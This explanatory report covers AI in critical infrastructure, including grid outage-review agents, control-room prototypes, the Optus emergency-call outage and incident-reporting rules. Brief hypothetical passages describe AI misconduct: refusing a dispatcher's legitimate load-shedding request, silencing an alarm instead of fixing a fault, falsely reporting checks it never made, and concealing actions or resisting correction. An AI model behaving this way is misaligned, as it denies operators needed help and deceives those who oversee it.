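# AI in Critical Infrastructure: What Counts as a Safety Failure, Who Answers for It and What to Verify Before Deployment

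## Critical infrastructure and the AI now entering it

Critical infrastructure means the services whose loss would seriously harm a society, such as electricity, payments and telecoms. The companies and public bodies that operate these services have relied on software for decades, and many use machine learning to forecast demand or spot failing equipment. More recently, operators have begun using foundation models, which are large AI models that a developer trains for general use and others adapt to many tasks. The best known are language models, which read and write text. Some operators now also use agents, which are AI systems that take actions through software tools as well as answer questions.

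An AI model that enters an essential service is judged by two safety standards. A power regulator checks whether the power stayed on. AI developers mostly test what a model writes or does, such as whether it gives false answers, helps a criminal or ignores its instructions. A model could pass all the developers' tests and still be unavailable during the one hour of the year when a control room depends on it. Whoever decides whether to admit the model has to satisfy both standards, and the law comes first because it determines who is accountable for the result.

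### What designation means

Designation is how a government places an organisation under special legal duties because so many others depend on its service. Some laws name organisations individually, while others cover every organisation in a defined class.

In the European Union, two directives from 2022 mostly determine which organisations the rules on critical infrastructure cover. Under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, each national government had until 17 July 2026 to name its critical entities across eleven sectors. An organisation qualifies if it provides an essential service, if it operates on national territory, and if an incident would significantly disrupt that service. The NIS2 Directive, which deals with cybersecurity, mostly covers whole classes of organisation. It applies automatically to medium-sized and larger companies in listed sectors, and to providers of public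 telecoms networks of any size. Banks and payment firms fall mainly under a third law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025.

The UK's equivalent, the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations of 2018, cover energy, transport, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure. Telecoms networks and payment systems have their own statutes and regulators. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) would extend the 2018 rules to data centres, managed service providers (firms that run other companies' IT) and load control (remotely adjusting how much power devices draw). It would also allow suppliers to organisations already covered by the rules to be designated "critical suppliers". *The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* (Shelby, 2026) calls this the most significant reform of British cybersecurity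 law in nearly a decade. The bill has not passed yet. According to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords are due to take the bill up again on 7 December.

Designation as critical infrastructure does much less by itself in the United States. A 2001 statute defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that their loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy or public health. Presidential policy sorts these into 16 sectors, each with a lead federal agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) coordinates work across them. But belonging to a sector mostly brings a place in a voluntary partnership, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The federal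 government also keeps lists of critical assets. One held 1,404 assets in May 2021, but CISA and others told government auditors that compiling it was of little use. In April 2024 a presidential memorandum replaced a decade-old policy, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024), and ordered another list, this time of "systemically important entities". In 2025 the Trump administration ended the legal framework for confidential talks between government and industry and directed agencies to hand most infrastructure risk management to the states. As of March 2026 the documents that would put the new policy into effect had not appeared.

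In the US, binding duties come from sector law. Companies that run the high-voltage grid must follow the standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). Those standards ran to 1,926 pages when *eGridGPT* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) described how much grid operators have to read.

On both sides of the Atlantic, the duty falls on the service's operator, who is largely free to choose its tools. This is practical because the legal tests depend on the consequences of losing the service, and the same software can be trivial in a marketing office and dangerous in a dispatch centre. Rules about a single tool also go out of date quickly. Regulators can
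 enforce the duty on operators through licences, inspections and fines, but may not have those powers over a software company in another country. US policy has moved the same way for a separate reason. The Congressional Research Service traces a shift from protecting particular assets to keeping functions running, with enough redundancy that no single component matters too much.

Under these laws, nobody certifies a model as fit for the grid. The operator chooses the model and is responsible for the consequences. (The EU's AI Act works differently, since it attaches duties to AI systems themselves.) Britain's critical-supplier power would change this arrangement slightly by placing duties on some suppliers. The UK government's examples are a company whose systems fail in a ransomware attack, disrupting rail ticketing and delaying prescriptions, and another that serves both water and energy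 operators from one underlying network. A company that supplied the same AI model to several utilities would look rather like the second example, but it is unclear whether it would qualify, and the duties have yet to be set in secondary legislation.

### One supply chain, from model to control room

An AI system in an essential service usually involves three parties. The operator runs the infrastructure and answers to the sector regulator. The model provider trains the model, and the integrator builds it into a product that the operator buys.

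One unusually well-documented case is the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs the grid for about 80% of the state and, as a "reliability coordinator", monitors the grid across much of the western US. When a power plant or transmission line needs repair, its owner must ask CAISO for permission to take it out of service. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* (Khuhro, 2026) reports more than 500 new requests a day for generators and 200 for transmission, with roughly 3,000 outages active at any time. Reviewing each day's outages takes analysts around 40 hours. These figures come from a vendor, as Khuhro is a senior vice president at the integrator, Open Access Technology International (OATI), which sells Genie, a set of agents it built with CAISO that now runs in production.

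Each agent in Genie has a narrow job. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* describes one that interprets the free-form notes on a request using CAISO's dictionary of operational keywords and flags discrepancies. Another looks for similar outages in the historical record. A third combines the results into a nightly report. According to Khuhro, the system processes all of the next day's 500-plus requests in under eight minutes, before the reviewers start work, and a further agent monitors critical outages as conditions change. Human reviewers see the evidence behind each recommendation and make the final decision.

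The model provider is harder to identify. OATI announced at the start of the pilot that it and CAISO would "evaluate and select AI models" together, and Latitude Media reported that OATI's engineers trained the underlying models further on CAISO's outage records and procedures. The models run inside OATI's data centres, so no grid data leaves the network. This suggests that OATI adapted models that somebody else had made, but none of these accounts names the maker. So if the base model has a flaw, the public cannot tell who made the model, and the maker may not know that its model is helping to run California's grid.

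Genie does not operate switches, but its mistakes can still affect the grid. Suppose the keyword agent misses a note saying that a generator's outage depends on a certain line staying in service. The reviewer, who has hundreds of requests to get through and a report showing no problem, approves both outages. Some days later, the real-time operators have less spare capacity than they think. The published results measure speed, so they do not show how likely such a miss is. At the 2026 panel that Khuhro describes, someone asked how to test for events a model misses. The answer was sensible but included no error rate. It was to compare the model's output with classical methods, check each use separately and keep people in the loop.

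### Operational technology and the Purdue model

Utilities use information technology for email, billing and documents, and operational technology to monitor and control physical equipment. Errors in operational technology can damage machinery or injure people. In a grid control room, the main examples of operational technology are SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which monitors and controls the grid, and the energy management system, which calculates the grid's current state and what would happen if a given component failed.

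The Purdue model ranks these systems by their distance from the physical process. In December 2025 CISA published guidance on AI in operational technology jointly with the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) sets current and possible uses of AI against each level:

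| Purdue level | What sits there | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | A source of data for training predictive models |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable logic controllers, remote terminal units | Small predictive models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA, operators' screens | Predictive models that warn of early equipment faults |
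| 3: site-wide supervision | Archives of operating data and support systems | Predictive maintenance; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Corporate IT, analysis of operational data | Language models and agents that improve workflows; threat detection |

Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, and language models at levels 4 and 5, possibly on data that the operator has exported from the control network. The word "typically" is the agencies' own, and they are describing practice here rather than setting limits on where each kind of model may be used, though the guidance later discusses oversight and failsafe mechanisms.

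The split makes engineering sense. A predictive model takes a fixed set of readings and returns a number or a category, which an engineer can later compare with what happened. A language model can accept and return almost any text, and its developers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. This variation is tolerable in a draft report, but much less so in a controller that must bring a turbine to a safe state every time.

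The separation is less clear at Level 3. The agencies include recommendations to operators there without specifying which kind of model makes them, and vendors now want language models to give operators advice. Genie is hard to place for the same reason. Much of its work is document review, which is a business-network task, but it concerns which parts of the grid will be available tomorrow. A system's level also indicates only how directly it touches equipment, so operators can't use it to judge how much harm the system's bad advice could do.

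The scheme also fits some sectors better than others. Telecoms companies have physical equipment in the field, but software increasingly runs the network. Payment systems have almost no physical process to protect, so their equivalent of a tripped breaker is a payment that does not arrive.

### Electricity: what is running and what is still research

Forecasting and maintenance are the established uses of AI in the power sector. Utilities predict demand so that they can schedule enough generation, and they rank equipment by how likely it is to fail so that crews visit the worst cases first. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) noted that many utilities had run such projects, but that many others held back because of the expertise, labelled data and computing they required. Foundation models lower that barrier because a utility can adapt a model someone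 else has trained. Large technology companies are also entering the sector. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that the South Carolina utility Santee Cooper has partnered with Google on AI-driven forecasting, and that a New York audit found risk in utilities' "growing dependency" on AI.

Poor record-keeping is one reason utilities don't use AI more widely. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reported in October that inconsistent outputs and outputs nobody can audit were limiting deployment. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done, or why. This is a more serious problem for an agent that recommends approving an outage than for a forecast, which can be checked against the next day's demand. The grid may get through a bad approval by luck, and then nobody will learn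 that the approval was bad.

Genie is the clearest example of language-model agents in daily use at a grid operator. OATI held sessions with more than 200 CAISO staff before building it. Operators then tested each agent separately in the pilot because "AI systems can hallucinate", as an OATI vice president told Latitude Media. CAISO is also testing foundation models that forecast spare capacity across the western grid. That work is at an early stage, and CAISO is comparing the results with those of older statistical methods before drawing conclusions.

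The best-known research prototype is eGridGPT, from the US Energy Department's National Renewable Energy Laboratory, now called NLR. Choi and colleagues presented it in May 2024 as the first research effort to apply language models to decisions in a grid control room. An operator asks a question in ordinary language. The model uses the relevant procedures to suggest actions, and a digital twin (a physics-based simulation of the grid) tests them. eGridGPT then recommends the option that performed best, and the operator decides whether to act on it. The designers said they left that decision to a person because eGridGPT has no legal accountability and no means of carrying out its own suggestions.

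The simulation is the most interesting part of the design. A language model can propose a switching plan that reads well but would overload a line, and a power-flow calculation can catch that. This only helps if the simulated grid matches the real one, which was the focus of the first test. Control rooms and planning departments often keep separate models of the same network, with different names for the same equipment. The researchers prompted Mistral 7B, a small language model, to match the names. They then simulated a real grid event on the converted model and found that power flow and frequency closely followed the energy management system's record. The result is useful for a tedious clerical task, but it isn't evidence that eGridGPT gives good advice in an emergency.

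NLR's slides *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (December 2025) list the intended uses as automated outage studies, at 1,000 scenarios in 30 minutes, and sorting through alarms that can reach 1,000 an hour. The laboratory's web page *Generative Artificial Intelligence for the Power Grid* still presents the work as research.

Other laboratories are working on the weak points. Khuhro reports that researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) found language models inventing categories of grid data or answering in the wrong query language. They address this by giving agents a standard vocabulary for grid data and having them call conventional power-flow software for the calculations. The Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, is exploring models that run on a utility's own premises, with operational data kept separate from the model.

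Federal money is now speeding up this work. The U.S. Department of Energy has made the grid one of 26 challenges in its Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI, and hopes to make planning and operating decisions 20 to 100 times faster. It has selected 278 projects, of which universities lead 168, national laboratories 87 and companies only 19, which suggests that most are far from use in a control room. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory leads 16, and its awards include work on grid planning and operations (PNNL, 2026). The largest grid project with a published budget among these announcements is at Brookhaven National Laboratory, with $14.2 million over three years for a foundation model of the grid that simulates what happens when new loads connect. *Brookhaven Lab to Lead $14M AI Project for Nation's Electric Grid* gives the target as a billion scenarios in 24 hours.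 Planners would use such a model months or years ahead, while other Genesis awards are for tools to support operators in real time, according to *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026). Separately, department officials told Federal News Network in November 2026 that AI was already helping them find weak points in the grid and model how critical systems depend on one another.

### Telecoms and payments

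Telecoms companies have network operations centres, the counterpart to the control room, where staff watch for faults and reroute traffic around them. AI agents designed for these centres read alarms, work out a probable cause, and propose or carry out a repair. In March 2025, Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud announced RAN Guardian, an agent built on Google's Gemini models. It monitors the radio access network, the masts and equipment that connect phones, and is designed to take corrective steps as well as find faults. Google supplies the model and helped to build the product, so it fills two of the three roles that are separate in California. An announcement like this gives a good indication of what the partners intend, but it is weak evidence of how much of a live network depends on the agent.

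Payment card networks have long used AI to score transactions for fraud while the customer waits. Visa says it has used neural networks for this since 1993. In February 2024, Mastercard announced a version that uses generative AI and said it responds in under 50 milliseconds, which is too fast for a person to review the decision. If such a model goes wrong, it may decline thousands of legitimate payments before anyone notices. For those customers, the payment system has failed even though every server is running.

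Language models enter payments less visibly, through software maintenance. Banks run on old code that few programmers know well. In 2025, Morgan Stanley reported that an in-house tool built on OpenAI's models had turned nine million lines of such code into plain-English specifications from which programmers could write replacements. The model never handles a payment, but an error in its work could reach customers months later, in software that looks like any other release.

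Agents that start payments are newer. Visa and Mastercard both launched programmes for them in April 2025. The agent receives a token instead of a card number, and the token is tied to that agent and to limits the customer has set. The payment network's operator receives instructions from agents it did not deploy, which other companies built and customers chose. It has to distinguish purchases the customer wanted from purchases an agent got wrong.

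### Alignment

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what the people responsible for it intend, including in situations that nobody spelled out. It is separate from skill, which is what a model lacks when it misreads a diagram. A model is misaligned if it can fix a fault but silences the alarm instead because it was told to reduce alarms. Researchers also use the word for larger worries, such as very capable systems that deceive their developers or resist correction. For an infrastructure operator, it is more useful to consider specific alignment properties, which are testable features of how a model behaves, such as staying within its authority or reporting its own actions truthfully.

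## Defining failure by the service and not only by the model's output

An AI developer, a protection engineer and a utility's regulator can disagree about whether anything failed in the same event, because each defines failure according to what they are responsible for. An operator that puts a model into an essential service needs all three definitions.

### Three ideas of failure

AI developers look for failure in what a model writes or does. This suits a general-purpose product, because the developer rarely knows where the model will be used and so tests for behaviour that would be bad almost anywhere.

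Functional safety engineers ask whether equipment could hurt people or damage property. In this sense, a boiler above its pressure limit has failed even if it hasn't burst. They build protective systems that bring equipment to a safe state, which is very often "off". CISA and ASD's ACSC, the Australian cybersecurity agency, use "safety" to mean only functional safety in their joint guidance on AI in operational technology.

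Infrastructure law focuses on whether people still get the service. A blackout affects customers in the same way whether a storm, a typing error or a malfunctioning model caused it.

An event can count as a failure under one definition and not under another:

| Event | Harmful or misaligned model behaviour | Dangerous equipment | Loss of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent falsely reports that it checked an outage request, and a reviewer catches it | Yes | No | No |
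| A power line sparks above dry grass while the current keeps flowing | No | Yes | No |
| A utility switches off a line so that it cannot start a fire | No | No | Yes |
| A model goes offline during a storm, and dispatchers restore power more slowly | No | No | Yes |
| An agent told to reduce alarms silences one on an overheating transformer, which then fails | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Utilities switch off lines to prevent fires. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Idaho National Laboratory, describes how Pacific Gas and Electric cuts power in parts of California when high winds follow a drought. It also mentions that operators in Utah cut power to more than 800 homes to protect a woman who had climbed onto a live transformer. A functional safety engineer would call both decisions successes.

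Switching off makes a power line safe, but it is the hazard in a phone network that carries emergency calls. An operator therefore can't simply adopt the practices of functional safety and has to start from how its own sector defines a working service.

### How each sector measures its service

Electricity customers need enough power at roughly the right voltage and frequency. Frequency is the number of cycles the alternating current completes each second, and it falls when demand exceeds generation. Britain's 2002 supply regulations let frequency vary by 1% either side of 50 hertz and household voltage range from 6% below 230 volts to 10% above. Grid operators normally keep frequency much closer to target than that. Stewart and colleagues give 59.8 to 60.2 hertz as a typical range for American grids, which run at 60 hertz, and warn that a model must treat a drop of 0.2 hertz as a major event.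 That drop is a third of one percent, which a model that doesn't account for how power systems work could easily treat as noise.

Engineers use the term "unserved load" for the power that customers wanted but did not get. A shortfall of 500 megawatts for two hours leaves 1,000 megawatt-hours unserved. Regulators also follow averages such as SAIDI, which divides the total minutes of customer interruption by the number of customers a utility serves, and CAIDI, which divides the same total by the number of customer interruptions. If a utility with a million customers cuts off 10,000 of them for 100 minutes, the CAIDI for that event is 100 minutes, but the event adds only one minute to SAIDI. A long outage in one town can therefore have little effect on a utility's SAIDI.

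Sometimes an operator has to cut part of the service to save the rest. In February 2021, record cold pushed demand in Texas to 69 gigawatts, compared with 67 for an extreme winter peak, according to Kroposki's *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, a talk from the US laboratory NLR. The grid operator ordered utilities to disconnect customers because a further fall in frequency could have blacked out most of the state.

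Measuring the service can also show AI's benefits. Entergy Louisiana uses AI on smart-meter data to find transformers that are close to failing. Stewart and colleagues cite a report that the system has prevented 536 outages and more than 48,000 minutes of interruption. Such figures are hard to check because nobody can observe an outage that didn't happen. But if they are roughly right, a utility that rejected the tool would have more service failures.

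Payment systems have to meet deadlines. The Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures (CPMI) and IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, publish principles for the systems on which financial markets depend. According to CPMI-IOSCO's *Implementation monitoring of PFMI* (2021), Principle 17 says the operator of such a system should have a plan to restore critical IT within two hours of a disruption. The plan should also allow it to complete settlement, the final transfer of money or securities, by the end of the same day, even in extreme circumstances. A bank that is paid late may be unable to pay others. That is why the two bodies' later guidance on cyberattacks, quoted by the Association of Corporate Treasurers, ties financial stability to settling obligations "when they are due".

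The two-hour target applies to plans, which may not work in practice. CPMI-IOSCO surveyed 38 infrastructures in 29 jurisdictions, including 14 payment systems. Almost all said their plans met the target, but the reviewers doubted it. A few operators did not explicitly aim for two hours. Others appeared to have their main and backup sites within commuting distance of each other, so one event could keep both sets of staff away. The reviewers rated this a serious concern. Infrastructures generally kept running through the early months of Covid-19, but sending staff home to work is an easier test than losing two sites at once.

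Measuring outage time also doesn't capture the harm when a fraud model declines legitimate payments while every server keeps running. An operator that uses a fraud model needs another measure, such as the share of legitimate payments that go through.

In telecoms, the strictest measure of service is whether emergency calls get through. Australia's communications regulator, ACMA, says carriers must ensure that these calls connect "at all times".

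### The Optus outage

In September 2025 Optus, Australia's second-largest carrier, had an outage that involved no AI but shows why failure should also be defined by the service. Shortly after midnight on 18 September, staff at its contractor Nokia locked a network gateway to prepare for a routine firewall upgrade. Optus had sent them incorrect instructions, and they had chosen an old procedure that did not divert calls first. Kerry Schott, who reviewed the outage for Optus, found at least ten mistakes, as Manekar and Lahiri (2025) reported in *Inquiry into deadly Optus emergency call outage found failures in firewall upgrade*. Ordinary calls still connected by another route, but most calls to Triple Zero, the emergency number, did not. The outage lasted almost 14 hours, and two of the failed calls ended in deaths.

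The trade newsletter CommsDay gave a more detailed account of Schott's findings, which TelSoc, an Australian telecoms association, republished. Of 605 attempts to reach Triple Zero, 150 succeeded. A phone that can't reach its own network should connect an emergency call through any other network in range, but only 66 calls got through that way. The other 84 connected by a different path within Optus.

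Part of the explanation may be a timer that controls how long a phone keeps trying one route before it looks for an alternative. Optus had set it to ten seconds, while other Australian carriers use 150 to 600 seconds. Optus had shortened it because the regulator was concerned that some Google Pixel phones could not reconnect to Triple Zero after a failed call. During the outage, the short setting seems to have made a successful switch less likely. Some phones also searched for a 3G network, which no longer existed. Even a successful switch could take 40 to 60 seconds, and Schott thought people in an emergency were unlikely to wait that long, according to iTnews' *Optus review uncovers 40-60 second delay with emergency calling camp-on*.

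Optus was slow to notice the outage because its monitoring did not show that emergency calls were failing. Its chief executive, Stephen Rue, said that the network's telemetry had shown nothing abnormal and that the company did not specifically monitor emergency calls, as reported in iTnews' *Optus firewall upgrade behind 13-hour Triple Zero outage*. Schott found that the monitoring Optus did have used national totals, which hid the failure in individual states. Nokia had rated the upgrade as having "no impact", so the upgrade did not get a deeper engineering review. Five customers rang Optus to report that they couldn't reach Triple Zero, but the call centre escalated none of their reports. At 2.52 that afternoon, the company told the federal communications department, DITRDCSA, that the fault might have affected up to ten calls.

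The outage was a grave failure under the telecoms measure, and the law treats it as one, even though no equipment had become dangerous and most of the network was working. In July 2026 ACMA (2026) took Optus Mobile to the Federal Court, alleging 1,005 contraventions of its duties to give callers access to the emergency service and to carry their calls to it. The court can impose up to A$250,000 for each contravention, or about A$251 million in total.

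Optus had another outage on 11 September 2026. It lasted 76 minutes, according to The Straits Times' *Singtel-owned Optus apologises for outage that disrupted emergency calls in Australia* (2026), and blocked 46 emergency calls, according to the headline of Information Age's *Another Optus mobile outage blocks 46 Triple Zero calls* (2026). If those 76 minutes were a network's only downtime in a year, it could still advertise availability of 99.98%. This matters to anyone buying access to a hosted AI model, because a promise of 99.9% availability permits almost nine hours of downtime a year and doesn't guarantee that the downtime will come when demand is low.

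### What changes when a service depends on the model

Stewart and colleagues divide an AI system's performance into availability, accuracy and delay, and trace how each affects the grid. An unavailable system can delay fault isolation, an inaccurate one can send crews or power to the wrong place, and a slow one can give advice too late to use. Their scheme covers much of what an operator takes on when it embeds a model, but it needs some additions for foundation models, which can decline to answer, and for models that many organisations share.

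An operator should count a model's refusals of legitimate requests as downtime. A chatbot's refusal is usually only an annoyance, but a refusal in critical infrastructure can hold up an emergency response. If a storm leaves a region short of power, for example, a dispatcher might ask a model which neighbourhoods to disconnect first and how. Out of context, this reads like a request for help with blacking out a town, which a developer has good reason to train a general-purpose model to refuse. The developer's tests may even score the refusal as a success, but for the dispatcher the tool has failed when it was most needed. An outage at the model provider has the same effect but is easier to detect, because monitoring software still registers a server that returns refusals as healthy.

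The effect of downtime depends on what the tool does. Stewart and colleagues say that staff who lose a fault-location tool can probably do the work by hand, whereas losing the outage management system may leave customers without power for longer. Running the model on the operator's own computers removes the dependence on a provider's servers. Kroposki lists this among the aims for eGridGPT, the laboratory's control-room prototype, and says NERC's cybersecurity standards currently allow no cloud service. A local copy can still refuse requests, because it has the same training as the hosted model.

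A correct output can also become wrong if it arrives too late. Stewart and colleagues give the example of an AI system that should adjust a battery within one second but whose data takes five seconds to arrive. Suppose the battery is there to correct a dip in frequency. After five seconds, other plants may already have made up the shortfall, and the battery's extra power could push the frequency too high. The model's calculation was correct only for the grid's earlier state. An average response time won't reveal this problem, because computers slow down under heavy load, as when many users request help at once during a storm. The operator needs to know the slowest response it is likely to get. A planner studying next summer's demand can tolerate these delays.

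High volume makes small error rates matter. Kroposki's figure for a flood of alarms in a control room is 1,000 an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. Suppose that a model sorts these alarms and handles 99.9% of them correctly, a rate chosen here only for the arithmetic. It then mishandles:

1,000 × 0.001 = 1 alarm an hour

That comes to 24 errors a day if the flood lasts all day, or about three in a three-hour storm. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in a given hour is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

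The accuracy figure also leaves out which alarms the model gets wrong. If only ten of the 1,000 need action, a model that dismissed every alarm would be 99% accurate. A model with 99.9% accuracy could miss one important alarm in ten if its one error an hour always fell among those ten. CISA and ASD's ACSC therefore tell operators to learn how often a system raises false alarms and how often it misses real events, and to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real ones. The errors probably won't be spread evenly over time, because floods of alarms come on unusual days, which a model's training data is likely to cover worst.

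A dispatcher working alone would not necessarily do better. Nobody can read an alarm every 3.6 seconds for long, and a tired person would surely miss more than one an hour. The operator has to find out which alarms the model drops and whether anything else would catch them.

Sharing a model creates a risk that no single customer can see in its own tests. If a dozen banks license the same fraud model and an update misreads a new format for hotel bookings, all twelve start declining the same legitimate payments at once. A traveller whose card fails tries one from another bank, and it fails too. Engineers call this common-cause failure, and it can make a backup useless. Stewart and colleagues' list of the risks of AI on the grid includes synchronised responses that destabilise frequency or voltage. Financial regulators are already looking at shared suppliers more generally, and a discussion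 paper from CPMI-IOSCO (2026) considers the risk that outside providers pose to market infrastructures as a group.

Harm can arise even when every part does what its maker specified. The Optus timer is close to an example. It ran for the ten seconds that Optus had chosen for a sensible reason, the phones looked for other networks as their makers had programmed them to, and the carriers had closed 3G on purpose. The outage itself began with plain mistakes, but those don't explain why rival networks picked up so few of the calls. AI agents could produce similar combinations. One agent might put lightly used phone masts into sleep mode at night to save energy, while another takes faulty masts out of service. Both could pass their tests and together leave a valley without coverage.

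Stewart and colleagues see a related danger in the supply chain, where the people who build the underlying model may not understand what the utility most needs from it. CISA and ASD's ACSC write that adding AI to an operational network "inevitably generates new failure states". Testing the model by itself won't find all of these, because some occur only when the model and the network are combined.

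Staff can also lose the ability to work without the model, so slowly that nobody notices. Some of the infrastructures that CPMI-IOSCO surveyed relied entirely on manual, paper-based arrangements for urgent payments. Such an arrangement works while people still know how to decide which payments are urgent and process them by hand. After a model has done the sorting for three years, those people may have left, even though the written plan hasn't changed. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn of the same loss of skill among staff who run physical equipment. A good model makes the problem worse because it rarely fails, so staff get little practice. Regular drills would help, but they take up some of the time the model was supposed to save.

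### The objection that this is only reliability

Engineers already use the word "reliability" for keeping a service running. A sceptic could fairly object that if an operator files every slow answer and server outage under "safety", the word no longer helps anyone decide what to fix first. The cybersecurity agencies kept their definition narrow to avoid this confusion. Safety and continuity also sometimes conflict. A grid model trained to minimise lost load above all else might keep a line live in fire weather. A safety team that spends its week on uptime has less time to look for an agent that conceals its actions.

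There is good reason to record the kinds of failure separately, and an operator can do so without ignoring any of them. Stewart and colleagues rate the consequences of an AI fault on separate scales for the ability to serve load, physical safety, equipment condition, grid reliability and five others. When these aims conflict, they put life first, preferring a temporary loss of power to a wildfire, a severe injury or a death. They want designers to build that priority into a model's objectives and risk thresholds.

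The word "reliability" covers both services that people can do without for a while and services that they need to stay safe. If a model that ranks transformers for replacement next year is offline for a day, that is a reliability problem. A failed emergency call can become a safety problem within a minute because the caller has no time to find a substitute. Treating both as lost uptime would repeat the mistake Optus made with its national totals.

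The line is harder to draw for electricity. A two-hour power cut is a nuisance in most homes but can kill someone who depends on a ventilator. Cutting the power in fire weather may also take down the internet routers and phone masts that would carry an evacuation warning. No general definition will settle such cases, but for each job it gives to a model, an operator can write down who depends on the result, how long they can manage without it and what protects them in the meantime. If they can manage for only a few minutes and nothing else protects them, losing the model belongs on the same list of hazards as a sparking power line.

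## Comparing the thresholds at which a failure must be reported

Once an operator has decided what counts as a failure, it still has to find out which failures the law requires it to report. Infrastructure rules require operators to report so that a government learns quickly when a service is in trouble. The newer AI rules put the duty mainly on the companies that make the AI, so that governments learn what AI systems are doing. An outage caused by an AI agent can fall under both kinds of rule, or under neither.

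The table gives the triggers that matter most for an AI fault. Several of the rules have others, such as physical attacks.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Who reports | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 (EU) | An incident that causes or could cause severe disruption of the service, heavy financial loss, or considerable damage to others | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report a month later | Essential and important entities | National cyber response team or regulator |
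| Critical Entities Resilience Directive (EU) | An incident that significantly disrupts an essential service, or could | 24 hours, then a detailed report within a month | Critical entities outside banking, financial markets and digital infrastructure | National authority |
| DORA (EU) | A "major" IT incident: it affects a critical service and passes two of six thresholds, or involves a successful break-in | 4 hours after the firm classes it as major, and at most 24 hours after the firm learns of it | Banks, payment firms and other financial companies | Financial supervisor |
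| Form DOE-417 (US) | Uncontrolled loss of 300 MW of firm load for 15 minutes | 1 hour | Utilities and grid operators | Department of Energy |
| Form DOE-417 (US) | More than 50,000 customers without power for 1 hour | 6 hours | Utilities and grid operators | Department of Energy |
| NERC standard EOP-004 (US) | Uncontrolled loss of 300 MW for 15 minutes, or 200 MW at companies with a peak demand under 3,000 MW | 24 hours or the end of the next business day, whichever is later | Grid operators and distribution companies | NERC |
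| FCC outage rules (US) | An outage of 30 minutes or more that affects 900,000 user-minutes or an emergency-call facility | 2 hours for most networks, then reports after 3 and 30 days | Telecoms providers | Federal Communications Commission |
| CIRCIA (US, pending) | A qualifying cyber incident, or a ransom payment | 72 hours, or 24 hours for a ransom | Covered infrastructure organisations | CISA |
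| AI Act, Article 73 (EU) | A "serious incident": death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for disruption, 10 for a death, 15 for most others | Providers of high-risk AI systems | National market surveillance authority |
| Code of practice for general-purpose AI (EU) | The same harms, or a serious cybersecurity breach, if the model led to them | 2 days for disruption, 5 for a breach, 10 for a death, 15 for others | Providers of the most advanced models | EU AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
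| SB 53 (California) | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services |
| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | The same as in California | 72 hours, or 24 hours for an imminent risk | Frontier developers | An office in the Department of Financial Services |

Firm load is power that a utility has promised to supply without interruption. A user-minute is one user without service for one minute, so 30,000 users cut off for half an hour reach the FCC's threshold exactly. Frontier developers are the companies that train the largest AI models.

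Some of these duties have not started yet. CISA missed an October 2025 deadline for the CIRCIA rule, and *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the final version went to the White House on 1 October and was still there on 10 November. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. Critical entities in the EU must start reporting ten months after their government notifies them, so a company named just before the July 2026 deadline will have to start around the middle of 2027. An amendment postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027 for systems used in critical infrastructure. The Act's rules on general-purpose models became enforceable on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). New York's law takes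 effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

### One outage under every rule

A hypothetical event shows how these thresholds differ. A utility uses an AI agent to draft switching plans, which list the order in which staff open and close lines so that crews can work on them safely. The agent's plan does not account for a line that is already out for repair. A dispatcher approves the plan, the remaining line overloads, and automatic protection disconnects it. The utility loses 320 MW of firm load and 180,000 customers lose power. Staff reverse the plan and restore power to everyone after 50 minutes. Nobody is hurt and no equipment is damaged.

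In the United States, the outage meets one of the two DOE-417 criteria but not the other. The loss is above 300 MW and lasts longer than 15 minutes, so the utility has one hour to report it. If that hour starts when the outage begins, the report is due ten minutes after power returns. The other criterion requires 50,000 customers to lose power for a full hour. The outage affects more than three times that many customers but lasts only 50 minutes. If an outage about half the size cut off 160 MW and 90,000 customers for the same 50 minutes, it would meet neither criterion, although it might leave a city the size of Oxford without power.

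The NERC standard uses nearly the same megawatt test, so the utility must file that report too, and NERC accepts a copy of the DOE form. The loss probably counts as "uncontrolled" because nobody meant to disconnect the customers, but a lawyer might question this since staff opened the switches on purpose. The DOE form has a separate criterion for deliberate load shedding in an emergency.

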